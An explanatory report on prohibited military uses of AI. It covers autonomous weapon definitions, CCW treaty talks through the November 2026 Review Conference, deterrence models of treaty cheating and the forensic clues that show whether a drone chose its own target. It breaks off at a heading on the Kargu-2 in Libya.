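# Detecting Prohibited Military AI Use: Verification, Escalation and International Norms

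## Which military uses of AI are prohibited today?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Several countries make or own such weapons. Armies also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, and steer drones whose pilots have lost the radio link. As of December 2026, no general treaty specifically prohibits these weapons or uses. The laws of war apply to AI weapons as they do to any other weapon, and some governments have added voluntary promises. Diplomats in Geneva have spent twelve years discussing whether to go further.

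If a state were caught letting a weapon choose its own targets, the seriousness of the charge would depend on which rule, if any, the state had broken.

### One drone, several modes

A small attack drone may carry a camera, a warhead, a radio link and an onboard computer that can recognise vehicles. When a pilot watches the video feed and steers the drone into a truck, it is a remotely operated weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon for which a human at a distance orders each attack.

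Suppose instead that software marks six vehicles on the pilot's screen and recommends one, and the pilot presses "approve". The software is then a decision-support system, which proposes targets or actions to people who formally make the decision. But in practice, a pilot with a few seconds per recommendation may approve nearly everything.

Now suppose the operator draws a box on a map, sets the target type to "armoured vehicle" and launches the drone. The drone searches the box, picks a vehicle and dives on it without anyone having looked at that particular vehicle. In this mode, the drone is an autonomous weapon system.

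A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by a person falls short of autonomy, though it is often described as autonomous. For example, a pilot may pick out a tank and lock on, leaving the software to fly the last kilometre alone when jamming cuts the link. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that the capacity to select a target separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support tool and from a munition sent at a target that a person has already chosen. Sari's example of a fielded autonomous system is the Israeli-made Harpy, which operators can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent.

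States have come close to agreeing on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They negotiate in a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS), which has worked since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Dutch chair kept revising, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final version, the chair gave an interpretation that is recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had rejected proposals to tie it to a weapon's purpose or primary function. If the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves, that counts as a specific group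 of targets. If they have named only a class of target and the machine decides which members of the class to hit, the weapon still meets the definition.

Under this definition, the drone above would still seem to count as an autonomous weapon system because of what its computer can do, even if the manufacturer sold it as remotely piloted and every pilot flew it by hand. An investigator can therefore use the definition to classify the drone, but not to determine which mode was on when it struck. The July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine raised that question in practice.

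The mode matters because most proposals for regulation rest on human control. "Meaningful human control" is the disputed standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop when force is used. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how states disagree about what the law requires. Some hold that the laws of war already require such control, which on the chapter's account implies constant, analytical human decision-making. Others say that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. In 2025, negotiators compromised on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states accepted while disagreeing about its status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the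 Red Cross (ICRC) think existing law implicitly requires control, while the United States regards it as useful guidance on how to obey the law.

The draft partly specified what "context-appropriate" control requires. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, Bonnie Docherty listed the components: a responsible chain of command; limits on the area, duration, target types and number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters; and a means of switching the weapon off. The drone searching its box on the map could meet all of these requirements. A weapon can choose its own targets and still be under "context-appropriate" control, so proof of autonomy would not by itself prove a breach even if the draft became law.

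### Law that already binds every weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, has no rules specific to AI, but its general rules already prohibit some uses of it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions before and during an attack. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful, whether or not it uses AI. The December 2025 draft restates these rules for autonomous weapons and includes a ban on using them where attackers cannot anticipate and limit the effects "as required by IHL".

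How the rules apply to a machine that picks its own target is less settled. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. (This duty is separate from arms-control "verification", discussed below.) The Lieber Institute essay divides the duty into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. People can complete all four before launch if they choose the target themselves. When Harpy is launched, there is no particular radar to confirm yet, so the machine has to do the last step later.

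Sari concludes that people may delegate parts of the duty to a machine that performs them predictably enough. He reads the ICRC as taking the opposite view, that the attack begins when the weapon is activated and users must satisfy themselves at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful. He objects that this view would imply that every autonomous weapon is illegal, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw. His objection has force against a categorical ban on delegation, but less against the practical limits the ICRC proposes, which are meant to make an assessment at activation realistic.

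The disagreement affects what evidence an investigator would need. Under the ICRC's approach, the important evidence is what the operators knew and how tightly they had limited the mission when they activated the weapon. Under Sari's, how well the recognition software performed also matters, and evidence of that may be much harder to obtain.

The rules that are legally binding also vary from state to state. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have never joined Additional Protocol I. According to the same United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the group on 4 September that each "must" in the agreed text reflects only the obligations a state already has, and that Türkiye does not accept the wording as settled customary law.

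### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made political commitments that are not legally binding. Since 2023, they have met at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to endorse general principles; Bruun and colleagues report that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Its signatories undertake to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways, but the declaration does not ban any weapon.

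The commitment closest to a prohibition concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement came with no text to ratify and no way to verify compliance. The UN General Assembly passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025, but these also create no legal duty.

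A government that broke one of these promises would face embarrassment and perhaps some strain in its diplomatic relations, but it could not be found to have violated a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The best chance so far of turning proposals into law came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. States can add protocols on particular weapons to the convention, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's great advantage as a forum is that its parties include all the major military powers, as the Government of the Netherlands points out. Its drawback is that decisions are made by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that this practice gives any determined state a de facto veto, and that the last new protocol dates from 2003.

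Beforehand, a group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a "draft protocol".

The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to the legal news service Jurist, the delegates approved a final document that gives the expert group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on these weapons. The document keeps Schialer's two-year timeline but drops the commitment to a protocol, leaving the instrument's legal form undecided. The group will draft the substance and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

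Accounts of the result differ more in tone than in fact. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) presents both a news summary reporting that diplomats could not agree to negotiate a binding ban and a Swiss government release welcoming "a significant step forward". The Swiss, who held the presidency, could fairly say that the group now has a mandate to draft an instrument. The ICRC was also accurate when it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

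Opposition came mainly from the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. It had made the same argument in September, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. At the same meeting, China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" but did not say what legal form it preferred.

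Several head-counts are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Count | What the states backed |
|---|---|
| 42 (September 2025) | A joint statement calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| Over 70 (September 2026) | The draft elements as a basis for negotiations |
| 98 (November 2026) | A legally binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| 163 (October 2026) | A UN committee resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument" |

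The figure of over 70 comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 98 is a campaign group's tally, and the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is firmer than Jurist's description of the same count, which includes states merely "open to" negotiating. The 163 is the largest number but the weakest evidence of support for a ban, since a voluntary code would also be an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against that resolution, and nine states abstained. A large majority of states wants rules, but that majority excludes some of the states most likely to use such weapons in a war.

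States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention the General Assembly, which can make decisions without consensus, and a separate treaty like those banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could contain stronger rules, but it would not bind states that stayed out.

### What the draft says about cheating

The text that the expert group will take up in 2027 deals more with how states should behave than with how violations would be detected. The December 2025 version relies on states to supervise themselves. States should review the legality of their own weapons, and the draft encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations". They must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The draft does not provide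 for inspectors, declarations of stocks, or a procedure for one state to demand an answer from another.

If anything, later revisions left less room for outside scrutiny. On 3 September 2026 the chair presented a new draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows that he shortened one of the closing paragraphs, apparently the one on internal investigations, so that it would not interfere "in internal matters". He also removed a paragraph from the December version that called on states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall" in it, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Without that paragraph, the text deals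 mainly with how states use these weapons, and a violation of a rule on use may leave little evidence once the attack is over.

The July 2026 draft included a requirement that could have helped an investigator, which was that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. A traceable weapon would presumably leave records of what it did, although the state that owned the weapon would also own the records. When the chair summarised the adopted report for the preparatory meeting, he listed the definition, the applicable law, human judgement and control, risk-reduction measures, and responsibility, but no verification measure. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, both of which an outside inspector would probably ask for.

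In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a strong basis for negotiation but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier clause limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The clause was included because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon finds it. To address weapons that target people, the ICRC proposed prohibiting any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine-ban treaty.

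### What a caught state would be guilty of

The following cases show how the layers apply during an armed conflict to a state that has joined no stricter agreement.

| Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commanders send an autonomous drone to hunt civilians | Breaks binding law, as the same attack with rifles would |
| An autonomous drone destroys a tank in an empty field | Breaks no rule if the attackers took feasible precautions |
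| An autonomous drone hunts soldiers by their shape | Breaks no specific rule, though striking a soldier who is surrendering would be unlawful; the ICRC's proposal would ban the weapon itself |
| An officer approves a software-generated target list unread | Involves no autonomous weapon; may breach the duty to check targets |
| The United States or China lets software decide on a nuclear launch | Contradicts the 2024 statement; no treaty specifically forbids the delegation |

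In the first row, the crime is killing the civilians, and the autonomy is incidental. In the second and third rows, the complaint is only about autonomy, and the accuser has no treaty to cite. Exposing an autonomous attack today therefore usually means exposing conduct that many states want banned but have not banned. The accused government can admit the facts and deny that it did anything wrong, which a state caught using a weapon it had agreed to give up could not do.

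Catching a state that breaks a prohibition involves three separate steps. Detection is obtaining evidence that a prohibited act may have occurred, such as a wrecked drone with target-recognition software on its computer. Attribution is establishing which state or group carried out the act, from serial numbers, flight paths or intercepted orders. Verification is judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement.

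Identifying who launched a drone does not establish whether it chose its own target, or vice versa. In a war between two armies with well-known arsenals, investigators may attribute a drone within minutes but never learn whether it was operating autonomously. If many groups can buy the drone, an analyst might extract a clear log of autonomous targeting but be unable to tell who launched it. Verification requires both facts and an agreed rule to judge them against. No binding rule on autonomy itself will exist before the expert group finishes its work in 2028, unless a group of states makes a treaty elsewhere first.

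## When does fear of detection stop a state from breaking a ban?

If the expert group finishes on time and states adopt a binding limit on autonomous weapons, a government tempted to break it would consider how likely other states are to find out and what they would do about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms-control debate of his day focused on detection and neglected how states would respond to a violation.

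Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". He had a nuclear test ban in mind, and wrote that a government might conduct a secret test even if inspectors were almost certain to notice it, provided it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

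### What the violator stands to lose

Iklé expected little from world opinion because outrage rarely leads to political or military changes that hurt the violator. He also wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". This is discouraging for efforts to limit autonomous weapons, because outrage is almost the only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, or for an autonomous attack that no existing rule forbids.

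Iklé saw some use in political and economic sanctions, mostly against cautious governments, since an adventurous one would accept the harm. He also doubted that the injured country would keep sanctions going. By the time it has proof, it cannot undo the violation, and it may have other long-term policies towards the violator that look more promising than punishment. International organisations could help to sustain the will to punish, though a clever violator could exploit their weaknesses. Iklé thought sanctions would probably fail without military measures behind them.

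Iklé called the milder military measures restorative. The injured country does whatever the agreement had stopped it from doing, until the military situation is back to what it was before the agreement. For example, two rivals might promise to have a person approve every drone attack. One then secretly lets its drones choose targets, and gains ground for six months before the other finds out and does the same. The rivals are now roughly where they would have been with no agreement, except that the cheat has had six months' advantage. It would have gained even more if nobody had noticed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and a government will accept that risk.

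This argument's weak point is its assumption that the violator would be no worse off without the agreement than with it. A state that signed because it feared an open race against a richer rival would be worse off if the agreement collapsed, so the threat of returning to that race would deter it somewhat. The threat is least effective against a state that signed reluctantly and expects to win the race, which is also the state most likely to cheat.

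Restoration may not be an option. Roberts points out that the United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russian cheating. An army that had kept autonomous software in reserve could respond in kind much more easily, but it would then be doing what it wanted banned.

Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé reasoned that a proven violation removes doubt about a government's intentions, so the injured countries stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend heavily on arms. The violator then has to reckon with a long-term reversal of its military fortunes, whatever it gained in the short term. Iklé thought this prospect would deter better than restorative measures. But he called carrying out the threat a "double sacrifice", because the punishing countries must pay for more defence and also risk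 a sharper arms competition. A violator can foresee these sacrifices and may conclude that the other countries will not make them.

One Cold War case fits the theory closely. When the United States signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, it thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely, because detection was nearly certain. The Soviet Union built one anyway, near Krasnoyarsk, assuming the American response would be tolerable. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examine this case and three others, and conclude that fear of detection and response partly restrained some of the violators. All four cases are violations, so the study cannot show how often such fear stopped governments from cheating at all. The three acknowledge this limitation and reply, correctly, that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. But an agreement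 that one party broke once may still have deterred many other breaches.

### What had changed by 2001

Roberts, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that governments had built much of the machinery for handling suspected violations that was missing when Iklé wrote. The United States alone had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, several of which had standing bodies to handle such suspicions. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigates alleged breaches of the chemical weapons treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The UN Security Council was the last resort under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. In 1992 its five permanent members declared that they would treat the spread of such weapons as a threat to the peace, which can be grounds for using force.

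These bodies let governments raise accusations and organise penalties, but could not give them the will to impose those penalties. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission that handled US–Soviet complaints "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The Security Council united against Iraq after 1991 and then split, partly because some members wanted to resume trade. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed since 1961, even though the setting had changed fundamentally.

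A ban on autonomous weapons would start with weaker enforcement. The draft before the expert group creates no compliance body. Roberts was also somewhat reassured that the worst violators of his day were isolated states, against which the major powers might act together, but the likely users of autonomous weapons include major powers. The United States and Russia, which led the opposition to a binding treaty in November 2026, can each veto any Security Council measure against themselves.

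Evidence had also become harder to agree on. Iklé had asked for proof that the public would find "authoritative and impartial". That standard is demanding but clear for a nuclear test, which either took place or did not. In later treaties, the line between permitted and banned activity was less clear. The biological weapons convention permits defensive research but forbids offensive work, and the two can look alike. A drone with both piloted and autonomous modes raises the same difficulty.

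The accuser's reputation matters too. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxic weapons. In 1998 the Clinton administration bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant and could not persuade critics that the plant had made weapons. According to Roberts, many allies came to regard American evidence as chronically unreliable, although he suspected that some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help impose penalties.

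Roberts treated Iraq's hidden weapons as a real and present threat, but evidence from the next few years favored the doubters he had criticized. Koch and colleagues report that after the 2003 invasion, coalition forces found that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of these weapons, mostly soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had broken its duty to disclose and to admit inspectors, so the charge of non-compliance was sound, but the belief that it was hiding large stockpiles was wrong. If a government accuses another of autonomous attacks, others will probably cite Iraq as a reason to doubt the accusation.

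Coalitions became harder to form after the Cold War because most members of a hundred-member treaty are in no danger from any particular breach. Soviet cheating on strategic weapons had threatened the United States directly, which gave Washington a strong motive to respond. Roberts noticed that Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. If a state used an autonomous drone in a border war, its neighbours would worry, but perhaps no other state would care enough to give up trade over it.

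*The politics of verification*, a SIPRI book chapter from the 1980s, argues that monitoring technology does not regress, because "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", while political will can reverse almost overnight. Better sensors permanently raise the chance of detection, but the chance of a serious response may fall again after an election.

### What speed adds

Iklé's argument concerns whether a violation draws a response and how much that response hurts. Timing also matters, because a violator benefits until someone notices. A small model with invented numbers and arbitrary units shows how these factors trade off.

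Say that a violation is worth *g* a month to the violator until its rivals adapt, by copying the weapon or learning to defeat it. Detection takes *d* months and adaptation another *r* months. The violator then suffers a loss *L*, from sanctions or a rival's rearmament, with probability *q*. Its expected net gain is

g(d + r) − qL

Set g = 2, r = 2 and L = 30. The violator's prospects are then as follows.

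| | Even chance of the loss (q = 0.5) | Loss unlikely (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after 9 months | +7 | +19 |
| Detection after 1 month | −9 | +3 |

If a state expects a 50% chance of punishment, it gains from a violation detected after nine months but loses from one detected after one month. The break-even point is five and a half months. If it expects only a 10% chance of punishment, it gains even when investigators expose the violation within a month. Detection at one month deters a state only if the perceived probability of punishment, q, exceeds 0.2.

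Iklé's complaint about restoration corresponds to setting L to zero in the formula. The violator then gains g(d + r), which is positive however fast the investigators work. Instant detection also fails to deter, even when q is 0.5, if rivals need more than seven and a half months to adapt.

Investigators can influence only *d*. Armed forces largely determine *r*, while *q* and *L* depend on governments. Spending on forensic laboratories therefore does little to deter violations if nobody expects a penalty.

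The model assumes that detection always comes eventually, that the monthly benefit is constant until rivals adapt and then stops completely, and that the violator knows all the numbers and cares only about the average result. Real leaders misjudge their opponents, and some gamble because they are already losing a war. The model also assumes that the benefit builds up gradually, which fits a campaign of autonomous attacks better than a single strike. If one strike kills an enemy commander, the attacker has the whole benefit before any investigation can begin, and only the prospect of the loss can deter it.

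The assumption most likely to mislead is that the speed of a verdict doesn't affect the chance of punishment. Delay may lower *q* because governments lose interest over time, but haste may also lower it because investigators have less evidence. A day after an attack, they may have a video and some wreckage; three months later, they may have read the drone's memory. Suppose a verdict after one month rests on such weak evidence that the chance of punishment is only 0.15, while a verdict after four months rests on stronger evidence and raises it to 0.5. With the other numbers as before, the violator ends up with +1.5 after the quick verdict and −3 after the slow one, so only the slower investigation deters.

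### Missed violations and false alarms

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) uses a more careful model, which drops the assumption that detection is certain. Lippitz and Strait, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether short-notice inspections would keep the Soviet Union to a treaty on strategic weapons. In their model, *x* is the chance that the inspecting country responds when the inspected state cheats, and *y* is the chance that it does not respond when the inspected state complies. The inspected state scores 1 for undetected cheating, 0 for being falsely accused, V3 for accepted compliance, and a lower value, V2, for cheating that draws a response.

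Complying is then worth yV3 on average, and cheating is worth xV2 + (1 − x). The state complies only if

x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1

The second term matters because a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be accused anyway. Suppose V3 = 0.7, V2 = 0.2 and the chance of catching a cheat is 50 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) If the inspecting country wrongly accuses a compliant state 5 per cent of the time, complying is worth 0.665 and cheating 0.6, so the state complies. If false accusations rise to 20 per cent, the value of complying falls to 0.56 and the state does better by cheating, even though the chance of catching it has not changed.

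From the ground, a drone that steers itself to a target a pilot has chosen could easily be mistaken for an autonomous one. If accusers treat every self-steering drone as a breach, armies get no credit for keeping a person in charge of choosing targets.

Lippitz and Strait also explain how inspections might deter cheating even if they never find anything. They wrote when American experts expected the Soviet Union to use every means to stop an inspection from exposing a violation. Even so, hiding a missile programme from inspectors costs money, for instance because the state has to scatter production over a wide area, and that expense makes cheating less worthwhile. Software is presumably cheaper to hide than a missile factory, but an army that trains thousands of operators to use a secret mode has to keep all of them from revealing it.

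Inspections can also backfire. If governments refuse to act until an inspection confirms satellite evidence, a violator that clears the site before the inspection escapes a response that the satellite evidence alone might have prompted. One proposed remedy is to design the rules for inspection and response together.

No formula determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about tolerable risk rather than seismological calculations. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

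### Warning and information

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies that history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, he writes, they have "information, not a warning". To count as a warning, the discovery must come while other states can still stop the violator from getting what it wanted, or can at least prepare for it.

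Whether evidence of a violation serves as a warning depends as much on how quickly other states can respond as on how quickly they can detect the violation. Suppose the violator needs *T* months to secure a permanent gain, while other states need *d* months to detect the violation and *r* months to adapt. They have a warning only if *d* + *r* is less than *T*. If adapting takes two months and the violator needs six weeks, even evidence found on the first day comes too late.

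The prospect of detection can deter a state that expects a penalty, because the penalty would hurt even if it came too late to undo the gain. Evidence that arrives late cannot protect the state under attack, however. If a country is losing a battle to autonomous drones, a conclusive report the following year would help it mainly in court and in preparing for the next war.

For training runs, Daley proposes continuous monitoring, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. He warns that monitoring close enough to give early warning can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so the inspected state restricts access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand still more intrusive monitoring. The problem would probably be worse for weapons in combat. A live feed showing which targets a person had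 approved would be valuable to the enemy, and few armies would provide one during a war.

Daley's point about copying may not apply as fully to weapons as it does to AI models. A model can be useful as soon as someone copies it to another data centre, but a drone also needs an airframe, a motor and a warhead, and building thousands of drones takes time and leaves traces. If a state has not yet built its fleet, monitors may have months of warning, whatever the software can do.

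Fear of detection deters less once an army owns drones with cameras and capable computers. The army could then add target selection through a software update, perhaps to the whole fleet within days, and remove it before investigators arrived. In the earlier model, *g* rises because the advantage reaches every unit at once. If it triples from 2 to 6, with detection after one month and an even chance of the loss, the violator's result rises from −9 to +3. But the other side can update its software too. If better jamming or decoys cut its adaptation time from two months to two weeks, the result falls to −6.

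Fast software leaves less time for a warning, but it does not necessarily make breaking the ban worthwhile. The side that updates its software faster has the advantage, and a state that has kept to the ban may be slower if it has never tested its defences against autonomous attack.

How much warning is possible also depends on what a treaty forbids. If it bans only the use of certain autonomous weapons, there is no breach to detect before the first attack. If it also bans making or installing them, a breach may begin months earlier, in a factory or a software depot, where inspectors might find it before anyone is hurt. The paragraph the chair cut from the draft in September 2026 would have covered part of that earlier stage.

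## Can investigators tell whether a weapon chose its own target?

After a suspected autonomous attack, investigators have to work from the defenders' observations, the debris and the attackers' communications with each other. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025), a war-studies researcher at King's College London, wants arms control to rely on this after-the-fact verification of how an army used a weapon. His essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta for the *RUSI Journal*.

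The older method of watching what states build and buy suits weapons that need special materials, such as enriched uranium, which takes cascades of centrifuges to produce. It is less useful for simple autonomous weapons, which take basic programming. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. Investigators do have plenty of downed drones to examine, because armies buy them cheaply and expect to lose them. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, said Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Russian drones of a single model each month.

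To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators must rule out two ordinary explanations. A person may have flown it by radio or cable, or may have chosen the target before launch, as people have done with cruise missiles for decades. Much of the available evidence bears on only one of these possibilities.

### What defenders can observe

A computer can react to a drone's video faster than a pilot can, and Kallenborn suggests that suitable sensors might detect the difference. If a truck swerves and the drone corrects its course a tenth of a second later, software must have made that turn, because people need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the video takes time to reach them. But a pilot may have locked on to the truck a kilometre earlier and left the software only to follow it. A fast reaction is stronger evidence that the software chose the target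 when the drone turns towards something that has just come into view. A slow reaction is weak evidence that a pilot was in control, since a programmer can add a delay.

Another sign that drones chose their own targets is that hundreds attacked together, because people would struggle to steer and coordinate them all. But Kallenborn acknowledges that the army may have programmed each drone to follow a satellite-navigation route, a kind of autonomy that has not much worried arms controllers. The number of drones also matters only within a single attack. Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones, and thousands spread along a front may have thousands of pilots.

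Adaptation in flight helps investigators distinguish a swarm from drones flying fixed routes. If defenders shoot down 20 of 100 drones and the rest immediately close the gaps, the remaining drones are probably exchanging information and adjusting by themselves. But a person could still have assigned their targets before launch, or a few operators could be steering the group as a whole. Investigators would learn more about target selection from seeing drones abandon one vehicle for another, especially if no operator could have known that the second vehicle was there.

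Radio silence is another clue, because a pilot normally steers by live video, which the drone has to transmit and defenders can detect. A silent drone probably has no pilot on the radio, but it may have one at the end of a cable. Some drones unroll a hair-thin glass fibre as they fly, which carries the video and commands without any radio emission. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, the drone that would later kill three people in Zaporizhzhia. A radio detector could not distinguish this piloted version from the autonomous one.

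### What the wreck can add

According to Kallenborn, a recovered drone with no apparent means of receiving commands very likely flew without an operator. Investigators would want to look for a fibre-optic spool, and to compare several wrecks in case a crash or fire destroyed the antenna on one. Even then, they would have shown only that nobody was steering the drone, which could have been flying to coordinates that an officer typed in.

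The processor is weaker evidence. Kallenborn notes that a drone may carry a chip designed for AI and still leave every decision to a person, because the same chip can steady the flight or guide the last few seconds of an attack. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described how the operator of a Ukrainian interceptor watches the moving targets, selects one and gives the order, after which the drone recognises the target and homes in on it. A wrecked interceptor would contain a camera, a capable computer and recognition software, even though a person had chosen the target.

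Kallenborn thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. This inference is reasonable for drones that recognise objects by camera, but not for all drones. The radar-hunting Harpy drone chooses its own targets and was designed before AI chips existed.

A drone can navigate by comparing stored aerial photographs of its route with what its camera sees, which is useful when jamming has blocked satellite navigation. A stored photograph of a particular building may mean that a person chose that building in advance. Neither kind of picture shows that the drone could choose a target.

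Investigators may learn more from the recognition software. Beskrestnov says the Russian drones usually run YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels each with a class, such as "truck". The list of classes shows what the developers trained the network to find. On a piloted drone, the software might only highlight trucks on the pilot's screen, which would make it a decision-support system. A drone that cannot transmit images cannot use the software this way, so the class list and the lack of a video link together are much stronger evidence that the drone chose its own target than either is alone.

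Flight logs and onboard video could come closest to direct proof. A useful log would show that the drone's software detected a truck at a certain second, that no command arrived, and that the drone then dived. Many logs contain only positions, heights and speeds, which would look much the same if a pilot were in control. Each army decides what its drones record unless armies agree in advance to keep sealed records of attacks.

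Evidence may also come from outside the drone. Intelligence services may intercept an order to launch drones in autonomous mode, or obtain training manuals that explain how to do it. But an officer who orders the launch of "AI drones" may mean drones that follow a target after a pilot has locked on to it. Kallenborn also lists policies, laws and public statements, which help to show whether an accusation is plausible if the government is open about them.

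The possible explanations for a strike leave different traces:

| What may have happened | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A pilot steered by radio to the end | An antenna, a receiver and radio traffic |
| A pilot steered through a fibre | A spool, and perhaps a glass thread on the ground |
| The drone flew to fixed coordinates | Navigation equipment, with no need for target recognition |
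| The drone looked for one building that a person had chosen | A stored picture of that building |
| A pilot locked on and software finished the attack | A control link and tracking software |
| The drone chose a target from a class | Recognition software and a list of classes, with or without a control link |

A drone that can either attack a target its pilot has locked onto or choose its own would leave the same hardware behind in both cases. Investigators could tell which had happened only from data recorded during the flight or from people who knew how the crew had set the drone.

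### The Kargu-2 in Libya

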